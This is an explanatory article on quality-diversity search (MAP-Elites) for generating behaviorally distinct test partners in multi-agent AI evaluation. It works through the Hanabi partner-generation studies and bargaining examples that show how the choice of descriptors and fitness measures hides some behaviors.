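# Quality-diversity search for behaviorally distinct multi-agent test partners

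## How quality-diversity search works and why evaluators use it

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that look for many solutions to a problem at once, each good by some score and each different from the rest in behavior. It comes from evolutionary computation, a field that improves candidate solutions by changing them at random and keeping the changes that help. Its early applications were simulated creatures and walking robots. Researchers who evaluate AI agents have since adopted it as one way to choose the other agents in a test. They have to choose these carefully because how an agent bargains or plays a team game depends on the agents it interacts with.

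The tested agent is the one whose behavior or robustness the evaluator wants to learn about. A test partner, or co-player, is an agent the evaluator adds to that agent's environment as a teammate, counterpart or opponent.

### The evaluator's problem

The easiest test partner to obtain is a copy of the tested agent. An agent that plays with copies of itself is in self-play, and an agent that plays with a different agent is in cross-play. Scores in the two can differ widely. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Bard and colleagues in a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Each agent had learned the game independently. With copies of themselves, the agents earned between 20 and 22 points, but when two different agents played together, the result was never higher than 5 and could be as low as 0. Their strategies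 worked well as long as both players followed the same one. Similarly, *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) explains that agents in games between two teams can adapt so closely to their training environment that their teamwork fits only those conditions, and can also become too specialized against the opponents they met there.

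Adding test partners does not help if the new ones behave like the old. Suppose two agents divide a pie, and each test partner demands a minimum share and rejects anything less. If all ten partners demand between 0.55 and 0.65 of the pie, a tested agent that always offers 0.65 will reach agreement with every one of them, and the ten results will provide roughly as much evidence as one. A partner that accepts 0.10 would show how much the agent gives away unnecessarily, and one that demands 0.80 would show that the agent can fail to reach agreement. Canaan and colleagues describe a similar pool, whose members all score well in self-play but barely differ. They judge it unfit as a benchmark because a single strategy that never adapts could probably suit the whole pool.

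Evaluators often keep the pool secret so that developers cannot tailor an agent to it, but this makes the results harder for other researchers to reproduce. Canaan and colleagues prefer a public procedure with a random element that generates a new, varied pool on each run. They base it on quality-diversity search because actively searching for variety lowers the risk of near-copies, while a quality standard lowers the risk of a pool of very different agents that all play badly. They also hope that a varied pool will resemble human players more closely, but they did not measure this.

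### Descriptors, fitness and the archive

Before the search begins, its designer chooses a descriptor and a fitness measure. A descriptor is a measured or assigned feature of a candidate, such as how often a partner gives hints or what share of a pie it demands. Fitness is the score the search uses to compare two candidates of the same kind. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), the descriptor typically describes how a candidate solves the problem, and fitness measures how well it does so.

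The best-known algorithm of the family is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites ("phenotypic" refers to a candidate's observable traits, as opposed to the code or parameters that produce them). It cuts the range of each descriptor into intervals, so that the space of possible behaviors becomes a grid of cells. The archive is the stored collection of cells and their occupants, and the candidate that currently holds a cell is its elite. If $f(x)$ is the fitness of candidate $x$ and $b(x)$ its descriptor, the goal is to find, for every cell $c$,

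$$x_c^* = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to } b(x) \in c.$$

A search over walking robots, for example, might look for the fastest robot that is tall and heavy, the fastest that is tall and light, and so on. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) also gives an example closer to test partners, in which the search is over chess programs. Fitness is the share of games a program wins, and the descriptors are how aggressively it plays and how quickly it chooses moves.

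Under this formula, candidates in the same cell compete for one place, and the search treats them all as one kind of behavior. For example, two bargainers might both open by demanding 0.60, but one drops to 0.40 at the first refusal and the other never moves. If the only descriptor is the opening demand, they fall into the same cell and the evaluator keeps at most one of them, even though a tested agent would need quite different tactics against each.

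### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune describe the default version in a few lines of pseudocode. The algorithm first generates random candidates, measures the descriptor and fitness of each, and puts each into its cell. If several land in the same cell, the algorithm keeps only the fittest.

From then on, the algorithm repeats a short cycle. It picks a filled cell uniformly at random, copies the elite in it, and alters the copy with a mutation operator, a procedure that makes a new candidate by changing an existing one. (Some versions also combine parts of two elites, which evolutionary computation calls crossover.) The algorithm then runs the new candidate in a simulation or game and records its descriptor and fitness. The descriptor determines which cell the candidate belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a less fit elite, the algorithm stores the candidate there, replacing any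 existing elite. Otherwise, it discards the candidate. The search stops when time or computing power runs out, or when the archive meets a condition set by the designer, such as a given share of filled cells.

A mutated copy can land in a different cell from its parent. Nobody knows a candidate's descriptor before evaluating it, so the designer cannot directly request a partner that demands 0.80. Instead, the search mutates existing candidates and evaluates the copies to determine which cells they belong in. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (Cully, 2021) describes a typical run as about 500 random candidates followed by perhaps 20,000 rounds, each of which handles a batch of mutated copies. Cully's own algorithm belongs to a later group that replaces blind mutation with more directed sampling.

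### A worked example

In the pie example, the descriptor is the share that a bargaining partner demands, and four cells of width 0.25 divide the range from 0 to 1. Fitness is the partner's average payoff in points over a set of games. The search considers six candidates in order.

| Arrival | Share demanded | Fitness | Cell | Placement | Sum of elites' fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0–0.25 | Cell empty: stored | 4 |
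| 2 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.50–0.75 | Cell empty: stored | 11 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.50–0.75 | Less fit than the elite (7): discarded | 11 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.25–0.50 | Cell empty: stored | 17 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 5 | 0–0.25 | Fitter than the elite (4): replaces it | 18 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.50–0.75 | Fitter than the elite (7): replaces it | 19 |

At the end, the archive holds a modest partner that demands 0.15 (fitness 5), a middling one that demands 0.30 (fitness 6) and a demanding one at 0.55 (fitness 8). The cell from 0.75 upward is empty. The partner with fitness 7 is gone, but the one with fitness 5 remains because it is the best modest bargainer the search has found. An evaluator would learn nothing about modest bargainers from a pool without it.

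Two numbers usually summarize an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an elite, here three out of four, or 75 percent. The QD-score adds up the fitness of all elites:

$$QD(A) = \sum_{c \text{ filled}} f(x_c) = 5 + 6 + 8 = 19.$$

The score rises when the search fills another cell or when a fitter candidate takes over a cell, as *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) notes in using the score for chemical compounds. Filling an empty cell raises the score only if the new elite's fitness is positive, so an elite with a fitness of −3 would lower it. The sum alone is also not enough to tell which fitness values produced it, since two elites with fitness 9 and 10 would also make 19.

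To calculate coverage, *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) divides the number of filled cells by the total number in the grid, whereas Mouret and Clune divide by the number that can be filled. A cell may be empty because no candidate with those features can exist, just as physical laws may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search failed to produce one. If no bargainer could ever demand more than 0.75 in this game, the archive above would be complete by Mouret and Clune's measure. It is far more likely that the search missed possible candidates here, because six candidates are very few.

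### How the method differs from its neighbors

The same six candidates illustrate how MAP-Elites differs from older methods. An ordinary optimizer would return only the partner with the highest fitness, the one that demands 0.55. Taking the top three hardly helps, because two of them (0.55 and 0.60) come from the same cell.

Novelty search ignores fitness. It rewards a candidate for how far its behavior is, on average, from that of its nearest neighbors among current candidates and a record of past ones. If we count only the nearest neighbor among these six partners, the one that demands 0.30 is the most novel, at a distance of 0.15, and it would be just as novel with a fitness of zero. A score that ignores fitness is of little use to an evaluator who needs partners that can play.

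Multi-objective optimization looks for the best trade-offs among several goals. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all goals. Suppose the goals are a high payoff and a large demand. Only the partners that demand 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 survive, and these three are similar. The partner at 0.55 has both a higher payoff and a larger demand than every partner that is dropped. Modest bargainers are lost because this method counts a low demand as a failure, whereas quality-diversity search treats it as another place on the grid.

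### Where the method came from

In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), Lehman and Stanley wanted a single run of simulated evolution to produce many kinds of mobile virtual creatures. Earlier systems tended to converge on whichever body shape was easiest to improve. Adding a reward for novelty did not fully solve this as long as all creatures still competed on the same scale. A cheetah's body is better suited to speed than an ant's, so ants lose, though both move in interesting ways. Lehman and Stanley therefore judged each creature's performance only against creatures of similar shape. Their runs yielded a wider range of working creatures, but the fittest individuals were less fit than those produced when all creatures competed with one another. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes this method as perhaps the first true quality-diversity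 method and credits a 2015 conference paper by Pugh and colleagues with introducing the field's name.

MAP-Elites simplified the idea by fixing the neighborhoods in advance as cells. Its first prominent use was in robotics, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which described each gait of a six-legged robot by the proportion of time each leg touched the ground. Each leg had five levels, which makes 15,625 cells, and a search in simulation found about 13,000 gaits. When the researchers then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg, it tried promising gaits from the archive and found one that worked after about eight trials and one minute.

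Cully and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other descriptors, including six picked at random from a list of 63, and the results hardly changed. The damaged robot needed only one gait that worked, and many ways of sorting gaits will leave such a gait somewhere in the archive. The choice of descriptors matters much more to an evaluator who reads the archive as a list of the behaviors that an agent has faced.

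In 2015, Mouret and Clune published the first detailed account of MAP-Elites and tested whether searching all cells together helps. They evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", using connection cost and modularity as descriptors. Over 20 runs per method, with equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or Lehman and Stanley's method, and filled them with better networks. Its best networks also outperformed those of the conventional algorithm, which searched only for performance. The trade-off between diversity and top performance that Lehman and Stanley found therefore did not appear here. Mouret and Clune suspect that the problem is deceptive, meaning that small steps toward a higher score lead into dead ends, and diversity is known to help in such cases.

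The ancestry of the elites supports their explanation. Most elites had parents nearby on the grid, but over many generations their lineages crossed long stretches of it. A mediocre candidate in one cell can thus be an ancestor of an excellent one elsewhere, and a separate search for each cell would discard it. However, Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment in it.

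### Two uses in evaluation

Evaluators use the same loop for two purposes, which differ in the fitness function. The first is to fill the archive with competent test partners. Each candidate is a partner, and fitness measures how well it plays. Canaan and colleagues, for example, used each candidate's average score in self-play. The tested agent is not involved in the search. Evaluators pair it with the partners afterwards, and they can compare any number of agents by testing them with the same partners.

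In the other use, the archive collects situations in which a given agent does badly. A candidate may be a starting position, a set of game conditions or again a partner, and its fitness rises as the tested agent does worse. Samvelyan and colleagues used this kind of search to look for weaknesses in an agent that plays simulated football, and sorted starting positions by the ball's location on the field. They measured fitness as regret, which is how much worse the tested agent does in a situation than the best available alternative would.

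A low score is a poor substitute for regret, as the pie example shows. Suppose one partner demands 0.90 and will not move. The tested agent refuses and gets nothing, but the best reply would have earned only 0.10, so its regret is 0.10. Another partner would settle for 0.30, but the tested agent gives it 0.60 and keeps 0.40 when it could have kept 0.70, so its regret is 0.30. A search for high regret would select the second case, where the agent made the bigger mistake, but a search for low scores would select the first. In practice, the best possible agent isn't available for comparison, so Samvelyan and colleagues compare the tested agent with a collection of other players and accept that the result may understate the true regret.

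The two archives serve different purposes even if they share a grid. An evaluator can use an archive of competent partners to see how the tested agent's results vary across kinds of partners. The average over all cells is harder to interpret, because quality-diversity search treats every region of behavior as equally important (*Quality Diversity* states this as an assumption) and real partners may fall into only a few regions. An archive of failures is specific to the agent that the search ran against, and retraining that agent can make the archive out of date. The archive can prove that a weakness exists, but the number of failures in it is not an estimate of how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

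## A full example: generating partners for the card game Hanabi

Canaan and colleagues tested their 2019 proposal on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with one descriptor replaced, then built an agent that used the archive to adapt to unfamiliar teammates. Together, the two studies cover the whole procedure, including a part that did not work.

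### The game

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per color, each in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees every hand except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses a token from a shared supply and points out all the cards of one color or one rank in a teammate's hand. A discard recovers a token. A played card scores a point if it comes next in its stack; otherwise the group loses one of its three lives. The maximum score is 25.

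Both studies use the two-player game. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), it starts with a deck of 50 cards, hands of five and eight hint tokens. Players may communicate only through hints, so a lot depends on how they interpret them. If some of the 1s are already on the table, most players who are told that their leftmost card is a 2 will assume they should play it, even though they haven't been told its color. Regular groups often agree on such interpretations, which Hanabi players call conventions. A convention can easily backfire if only one player follows it.

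### Agents as lists of rules

MAP-Elites needs candidates that it can change in small steps. In both studies, a candidate is an ordered list of 15 rules chosen from a set of 135. A rule might be to play a card that is more than 60 percent likely to be playable, to give new information about a playable card, or to discard the oldest card in hand. On each turn, the agent follows the first rule on its list that applies.

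The order of the rules therefore matters as much as the selection. For example, a rule for discarding a random card is never used if it comes below the rule for discarding the oldest card. The agent still passes unused rules to its offspring, where a change higher in the list may bring them into use. Canaan and colleagues chose 15 places because agents from their earlier work rarely used more than 10 different rules. This still allows about $9 \times 10^{31}$ lists ($135^{15}$), so a run can try only a tiny fraction of them.

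Each run starts with 10,000 random lists and then follows the usual loop. Mutation has a 0.1 probability of replacing each rule with a random one, which changes about 1.5 rules per copy on average and leaves roughly a fifth of copies unchanged. Half of the time, the algorithm also applies crossover, in which it picks a second parent and randomly chooses which parent supplies the rule at each position.

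Canaan and colleagues argue that this procedure can reduce human bias because the test designer no longer picks the individual partners. That seems only partly right, since people wrote the 135 rules and the partners in the archive can only do what those rules describe. In 2019 the same group acknowledged that rule lists are easy to evolve but somewhat limited in the strategies they can express.

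### The two descriptors

The communicativeness descriptor is the share of turns on which an agent gives a hint, counting only turns that begin with a hint token available.

The other descriptor is information per play, or IPP. Whenever the agent plays a card, the researchers count how many of the card's two features (color and rank) it knows. If an agent plays $n$ cards and knows $k_i$ features of card $i$, then

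$$\text{IPP} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i, \qquad k_i \in \{0, 1, 2\}.$$

Suppose an agent plays four cards in a game. It knows the color and rank of one card, only the rank of two others, and nothing about the last. Its IPP is $(2+1+1+0)/8 = 0.5$.

Canaan and colleagues chose these measures because they are easy to compute and because they judged that partners with different values require different strategies from a teammate. They meant IPP as a rough sign of experience. Beginners usually play only cards they know everything about. More experienced players are often willing to play a card they know less about, either because they consider why their teammate gave a hint or because they follow a convention.

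In 2019 the group had used risk aversion instead of IPP. Risk aversion is the average probability, from the agent's own point of view, that the cards it plays will fit. A teammate cannot work this out during a game. If your partner plays a card knowing only that it is a 2, the probability from your partner's point of view depends partly on the 2s in your hand, which your partner can see and you cannot. An evaluator with a full record of the game could calculate it, but the researchers wanted to build an agent that recognizes its partner's style while playing. Such an agent can work out IPP because it depends only on hints, which every player hears.

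Another advantage of the change is that an agent with low IPP can in theory play very well, whereas an agent with very low risk aversion cannot, because it has to play cards that it has good reason to think will fail. For example, two low-IPP players might agree that a hint about yellow cards means "play your second card". The player who receives the hint would then be right to play that card despite knowing nothing about the card itself.

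Neither measure records which convention an agent follows. Canaan and colleagues point out that communicativeness does not specify which hint an agent will give, and IPP does not specify how readily it plays a card. Two partners may both hint on half of their turns, but one always points to cards that are ready to play and the other to cards that are safe to discard. If their IPP also matches, they compete for the same cell, although a teammate would have to interpret their hints in opposite ways.

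Both descriptors run from 0 to 1. The researchers cut each into 20 intervals of 0.05, which gives a grid of 400 cells.

### Fitness, noise and cost

Fitness is an agent's average score over 100 games of self-play, and the counts for its descriptors come from the same games. In the 2019 paper, Canaan and colleagues defend self-play as a rough measure of quality because they expect an agent that scores very low in self-play to usually do badly with others too. An agent that scores high in self-play can still do badly with others, as Bard and colleagues found when they paired their agents with one another.

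The luck of the draw makes these averages uncertain. Across the final elites of the 2020 study, the score of one agent varied from game to game with an average standard deviation of 2.71 points, which puts the standard error of a 100-game average at about 0.27. For the most erratic agent it was about 0.7. A mediocre agent could therefore enter a cell on a lucky set of games and then be very hard to dislodge. To guard against this, the algorithm does not rely on the elite's old score. When a new candidate lands in a filled cell, the elite plays another 100 games, and the algorithm compares the candidate with that fresh average. (Noisy scores can bias an archive in other ways, which belong with the checks on a finished archive.)

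This precaution nearly doubles the number of games in a run. One million candidates already play 100 million games at 100 each, and after the early stages most candidates require an elite to play again. That many games is realistic for rule lists, which choose their moves almost instantly, but would be impractical for partners that need seconds of computation per move. After the search, the researchers had every elite play 1,000 more games and took their published scores from those.

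### What the runs produced

Canaan and colleagues ran the 2020 search three times, with one million candidates in each run. They counted a cell as filled only if its elite scored above zero.

| Run | Filled cells (of 400) | Best score | Mean score over filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 20.43 | 10.02 |
| 2 | 311 | 19.99 | 9.99 |
| 3 | 310 | 20.31 | 10.11 |

Coverage was thus about 78 percent in each run. The best elites had an IPP between 0.70 and 0.80 and a communicativeness between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers had expected this, because a good player sometimes has to play a card without being sure of it or leave a hint token for the other player. The top score in run 1 was slightly higher than the 20.07 scored by the group's best earlier two-player agent. It was well below the 24.61 average of the strongest self-play system of the time, but that system benefited from arrangements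 made before the game and was not expected to play well with strangers.

Scores vary widely between cells, which a mean of 10 does not show. The 2019 paper lists the score of every elite in its first run, which filled 326 cells with a mean of 8.20. The best elite scored 20.51, while 141 averaged fewer than 5 points. In the cells with the lowest risk aversion, no elite scored above 0.25, because any agent in those cells has to keep playing cards that it expects to fail. Some cells require bad play, so an evaluator who wants competent partners also needs a minimum score. Canaan and colleagues mention dropping the weakest cells as a possible remedy. Cui, Lupu and colleagues later described a broader problem in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They found that existing methods failed to produce teams that were diverse, strong and "reasonable" at once, where a reasonable player, among other things,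 does not sabotage the game.

Longer runs would probably not have filled many more cells. The three runs in 2019 used 1,000,000, 750,000 and 147,000 candidates and filled 326, 326 and 324 cells, respectively. The shortest run had a somewhat lower mean score (7.85), so the extra candidates in the longer runs mostly improved cells that already had an elite.

### Comparing elites from different runs

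A public procedure for generating test pools is useful only if each new run yields new partners. If run 2 rediscovered the agents of run 1, a developer could prepare a reply to each one in advance. Canaan and colleagues therefore took pairs of elites that occupied the same cell in different runs and compared them in three ways.

They first compared the rule lists. On average, two elites from the same cell had different rules in 14.26 of the 15 places, almost as many as the roughly 14.89 expected for two random lists. However, the 14.26 figure exaggerates the difference in how the elites play, because it compares the lists place by place. If two lists have the same rules but one has them all one place lower, nearly every place counts as different. The figure also counts idle rules.

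The comparison of actions is more informative. The researchers recorded 149,611 game states from self-play games by the agents of run 1 and checked which action each elite in a pair would choose. The two elites chose the same action in 62 percent of states. Two agents choosing at random would agree about 8 percent of the time, since there were 13 legal actions per state on average. A developer who knows a partner's cell can therefore use an older archive to predict much of its play, but far from all of it. The states came from agents playing with copies of themselves, so agreement might differ after a stranger's unusual moves.

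In the 2019 study, elites from neighboring cells of one run were more alike than elites from the same cell of different runs. The neighbors agreed in 66 percent of states and differed in 9.78 places, while the same-cell elites agreed in 58 percent and differed in 14.24. Shared ancestry is a likely reason, since Mouret and Clune had found that most elites have their parents close by on the grid. An evaluator who wants more variety may gain more from a second run than from dividing the same grid more finely.

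Finally, the researchers had the same-cell elites play together. In 2020 these pairs averaged 10.02 points, close to the 10.04 that the elites averaged in self-play. Not all pairs of elites cooperate this well. When Canaan and colleagues paired all 326 elites of the first 2019 run with one another, the average was 6.64, against 8.20 in self-play, and scores tended to fall as the distance between the partners' cells grew. The researchers concluded that their descriptors measure relevant aspects of playing style.

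That conclusion is fair for these agents but may not hold for others. These agents all draw on the same 135 rules, so they have much in common from the start. Two learning agents like those Bard and colleagues trained separately could well have the same communicativeness and IPP, and so land in the same cell, yet be unable to understand each other's hints.

### The partners that self-play excludes

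About 90 cells stayed empty in each run of the 2020 study. Many of them are in the corner with high IPP and low communicativeness, where a partner would seldom give hints and would play a card only if it knew a lot about it. In self-play, both players have these habits, so neither gets the information it needs before playing a card. The pair scores zero, and the candidate does not count as filling its cell.

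The same partner might do well with a teammate who hints freely, because it would then learn what its cards are and play them safely. It would also be useful for testing whether an agent keeps giving hints to someone who gives almost none back. The fitness measure excluded it by scoring every candidate on how it plays with itself. Better descriptors would not have helped, because the grid already has cells for this kind of player. Scoring candidates with a fixed partner who hints freely might fill some of these cells, but the archive would then favor partners who suit that teammate.

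Canaan and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2019. They described a hypothetical "timid" agent that never gives a hint until another player has given one. It could play normally with a teammate that hints first, but two timid agents would wait for each other indefinitely. The researchers expected such cases to be exceptions.

Their own results contain a milder case, in which the agents survived. Four neighboring cells, with communicativeness from 0.10 to 0.20 and risk aversion from 0.30 to 0.40, hold elites that scored only about 1.5 points in self-play. When paired with the whole pool, these elites averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 points, and they were the best available partners for ten other agents. All ten had a risk aversion below 0.2, so they tended to play cards they had reason to think would fail. The researchers suspect that an uncommunicative teammate suits such players because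 it withholds the information they need to make these mistakes. The four elites' self-play scores greatly understated their value as partners, and they got into the archive only because those scores were slightly above zero.

The study measured no human players, so it left open which cells people mostly occupy and how many play in the style of the empty corner. Canaan and colleagues place beginners at the high end of IPP, and some beginners may also forget to give hints.

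Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) have since partly answered the question in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They computed the same two descriptors for 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site and found an average IPP of 0.44 and an average communicativeness of 0.47. The players all used shared conventions, so we can learn little about beginners from this sample. The averages also don't show how much individual players vary, and some may well play in the empty corner.

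The human average IPP of 0.44 is surprisingly low compared with the archives, whose best elites had an IPP of 0.70 or more. Canaan and colleagues suspected that their agents with an IPP of 0.5 or less tend to play cards "recklessly", whether or not they have information. The human players were hardly reckless, averaging 23.37 points in the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. (The scores are not strictly comparable with those in the archives, because a third mistake sets the score to zero in the human games and the released games include none below 13.) These players could act on little direct information about a card because they could infer the rest from their conventions. Strong play with low IPP, described earlier as possible in theory, is thus how many skilled people actually play. The descriptors do not distinguish a convention player from a reckless one,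 so if an evaluator used the elite from the cell around 0.44 and 0.47 as a stand-in for a skilled human, the tested agent would probably meet a very different teammate.

### An agent that tries to use the archive

In the second half of the 2020 study, Canaan and colleagues asked whether an agent can play better with a stranger if it knows the stranger's cell. They first had all the elites of a run play several hundred games with one another. From the results they picked a generalist, the elite with the best average over all partners. They also drew up a response table, which lists for each cell the elite that scored best with that cell's occupant:

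$$\text{response}(c) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \text{score}(a, x_c),$$

where $A$ is the archive and $x_c$ the elite in cell $c$. For many weak partners the best response was an elite that gives a hint at almost every opportunity. The authors' explanation is that players who act rashly will still use information if somebody provides it.

They then compared three versions of an agent. The generalist version always plays the one fixed strategy. The oracle version receives the partner's true cell and follows the response table. The adaptive version infers the cell from a running estimate of the partner's communicativeness and IPP, then follows the same table. Each version played 1,000 games with every elite of every run, and the adaptive version carried over its estimates for each partner from game to game.

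| Version | Partners from the run it was built on | Partners from the other two runs | All partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 12.99 | 12.59 | 12.72 |
| Generalist | 12.25 | 11.93 | 12.04 |
| Adaptive | 10.37 | 10.34 | 10.35 |

The oracle, which knew its partner's cell, scored about 0.7 points more than the generalist. With partners from other runs, the gap narrowed only from 0.74 to 0.66. A reply chosen for one occupant of a cell therefore tends to suit another, even though the two agree on just over 60% of actions. This is perhaps the best evidence in either study that knowing a partner's cell on this grid helps a teammate. It again applies only to partners made from the same rules.

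The adaptive version did far worse than the generalist, and would have scored 1.7 points higher without adapting. To find out why, Canaan and colleagues compared one adaptive agent's estimates with the true values for its 311 partners. The estimates were off by an average of 0.11 on communicativeness and 0.27 on IPP. Each cell is 0.05 wide, so the typical error was about two cells on communicativeness and more than five on IPP, and the agent usually played as if it had a different kind of partner.

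Too little data can hardly explain the errors, since these were the agent's estimates at the end of the experiment. The errors were also biased in one direction. On average, the agent underestimated communicativeness by 0.07 and IPP by 0.20, whereas random errors would have largely cancelled out across so many partners. Waiting before adapting didn't seem to help either. When the researchers had the agent play the generalist strategy first, its performance after the switch did not vary much with the length of the delay.

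The authors suggest that a partner's measured behavior depends on its teammate. They placed each partner on the grid by its behavior in self-play, but the adaptive agent saw how it behaved with a different teammate. For example, if a partner plays any card that seems likely enough to fit, how much it knows about the cards it plays depends on how informative its teammate's hints are. A copy of itself might give hints that fully identify cards, while a stranger might give vaguer ones, so the partner's IPP would drop even though its rules had not changed. This explanation fits the one-sided errors, but the authors present it as speculation and did not test it by measuring the same partners again with several different teammates.

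If they are right, the problem also affects an evaluator who never builds an adaptive agent. A partner's cell in these archives describes how it plays with a copy of itself, and it may play differently with the tested agent. For their agent, the authors considered looking for descriptors that vary less with the teammate, and they noted that communicativeness seemed to vary less than IPP. They also considered having the agent try several strategies and observe how the partner responds to each.

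*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that starts with a set of possible partner strategies generated by MAP-Elites and updates the probability of each as the game goes on. The agent did better than a fixed generalist within ten games with the same partner. This advantage was reported for partners from the population the agent had trained on, which is the easier case because the partner's actual strategy is among those the agent considers.

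## Choosing descriptors and what each choice hides

In the Hanabi archives, a skilled player who follows conventions and a reckless one can share a cell, because both play cards they know little about. Similar mix-ups can happen in any game because of how MAP-Elites sorts candidates, so a designer can often predict before the search which differences between partners the archive may lose.

### Which differences count

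Sorting takes two steps. The descriptor $b$ maps a candidate $x$ to a point $b(x)$, with one coordinate for each measure, and the grid $g$ assigns that point to a cell. Two candidates $x$ and $y$ compete for the same place exactly when

$$g(b(x)) = g(b(y)).$$

When two partners share a cell, any difference between them matters only if it affects their fitness. They may differ in traits the descriptor does not measure, or in measured traits by amounts that stay within one interval. With intervals of 0.05, partners that demand 0.61 and 0.64 of a pie share a cell, while partners that demand 0.64 and 0.66 do not.

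An archive can still contain variation in an unmeasured trait by luck. Suppose the only descriptor is the share demanded, and the modest elites all keep their agreements while the demanding ones all break theirs. If the tested agent does badly against the demanding partners, the evaluator will probably blame their demands. The archive has no demanding elites that keep their agreements and no modest ones that break them, so comparing elites could not show that the broken agreements were the cause.

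### How behaviors go missing

A behavior can be absent from an archive for four reasons, and a better descriptor does not cure all of them.

| What happens | Example in bargaining | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: two partners share a cell, and the less fit one loses its place | Two partners demand the same share, but only one keeps its word | A descriptor that separates them |
| Low fitness: a partner has a cell to itself but misses a minimum score | A partner refuses almost every offer | A different fitness measure or a lower minimum |
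| Never produced: the search does not create the partner | A partner would have to remember earlier deals, but candidates have no memory | A larger search space or another mutation operator |
| Out of range: the partner's value lies beyond the edge of the grid | A partner holds out for 40 rounds, and the grid ends at 20 | A wider range |

If only one candidate falls in a grid cell, it is kept however low its fitness, unless the designer has set a minimum. The Hanabi runs required a self-play score above zero, which helped keep one corner of the grid empty.

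Some programs discard candidates that fall outside the descriptor's range. Others put them in the outermost cell, where a partner that holds out for 40 rounds competes with one that holds out for 20, and only one is kept.

An empty cell is at least a sign to the evaluator that something may be missing, but there is no such sign when different partners are merged into one cell. A search can fill every cell and still have discarded partners from each one that the tested agent would need to treat quite differently from the partners retained.

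### The agreement breaker

Suppose two partners negotiate in the same way, each giving up 40 percent of its opening demand before it accepts a deal. One, the keeper, then delivers what it promised, and both sides earn 5 points each. The other, the breaker, accepts what its counterpart delivers and gives nothing in return, so it earns 6 points and its counterpart earns none.

| Partner | Concession | Own payoff | Joint payoff | Agreements kept |
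|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 40% | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| Breaker | 40% | 6 | 6 | 0% |

If concession is the only descriptor, these two compete for one cell. With joint payoff as fitness, the keeper wins 10 to 6 and the breaker is left out of the pool. A tested agent that always delivers first would then look safe, because no partner in the pool would take advantage of it. With the partner's own payoff as fitness, the breaker wins 6 to 5, and the evaluator cannot find out whether the agent can build a profitable relationship with a partner that negotiates the same way as the breaker but keeps its word.

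Changing the fitness measure only changes which partner the archive leaves out. Running the search once with each measure would keep both partners but could still miss others. For example, a third partner might concede 40 percent, honor small agreements and break large ones. If it earns 5.5 points and the joint payoff is 8, it comes second in both searches and appears in neither archive.

Using the share of agreements kept as a descriptor solves the problem. The keeper scores 1, the breaker scores 0, and the selective partner scores somewhere in between, so all three stay in the archive under either fitness measure.

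The new descriptor, however, gives the same score to a partner that breaks half of its agreements at random and one that breaks the half with the largest deals. This difference matters because the tested agent could protect itself against the selective partner by splitting a large deal into small steps, which would help much less against the random one. The descriptor is also undefined for a partner that never reaches an agreement, because the denominator is zero. The designer has to decide in advance whether such partners get their own cell or stay out of the archive.

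### The cost of more descriptors

Measuring everything that might matter quickly multiplies the number of cells. With 20 intervals per descriptor, $d$ descriptors make $20^d$ cells, and a fixed number of evaluations must be spread across all of them.

| Descriptors | Cells | Evaluations per cell, from one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 160,000 | about 6 |

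These are averages, and some cells will receive far fewer candidates than others. At around six attempts per cell, an elite has beaten hardly any competitors, so the archive may be varied but its members will often play badly. Evaluating an agent against the full archive would also take 16 million games, at 100 games with each of 160,000 partners.

Wider intervals leave more evaluations for each cell. Four descriptors with five intervals each make only 625 cells, with 1,600 evaluations per cell, but partners that demand 0.61 and 0.79 now count as the same kind. Some descriptors can have fewer intervals than others. Two may be enough for a difference as basic as whether a partner can be trusted, so a designer who already has a grid of 400 cells could add the share of agreements kept, split into "less than half" and "half or more". That makes 800 cells and leaves 1,250 evaluations for each.

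Another option is to keep separate grids. Two grids with two descriptors each have 800 cells in total, compared with 160,000 for a single grid with all four, and the search can offer every candidate to both. But separate grids can lose unusual combinations. The search could discard a partner that concedes a lot, talks little, keeps its word and retaliates hard, even if no other partner combines all four traits. This happens when one fitter partner concedes and talks as much, taking its cell in the first grid, and another is just as honest and retaliatory, taking its cell in the second.

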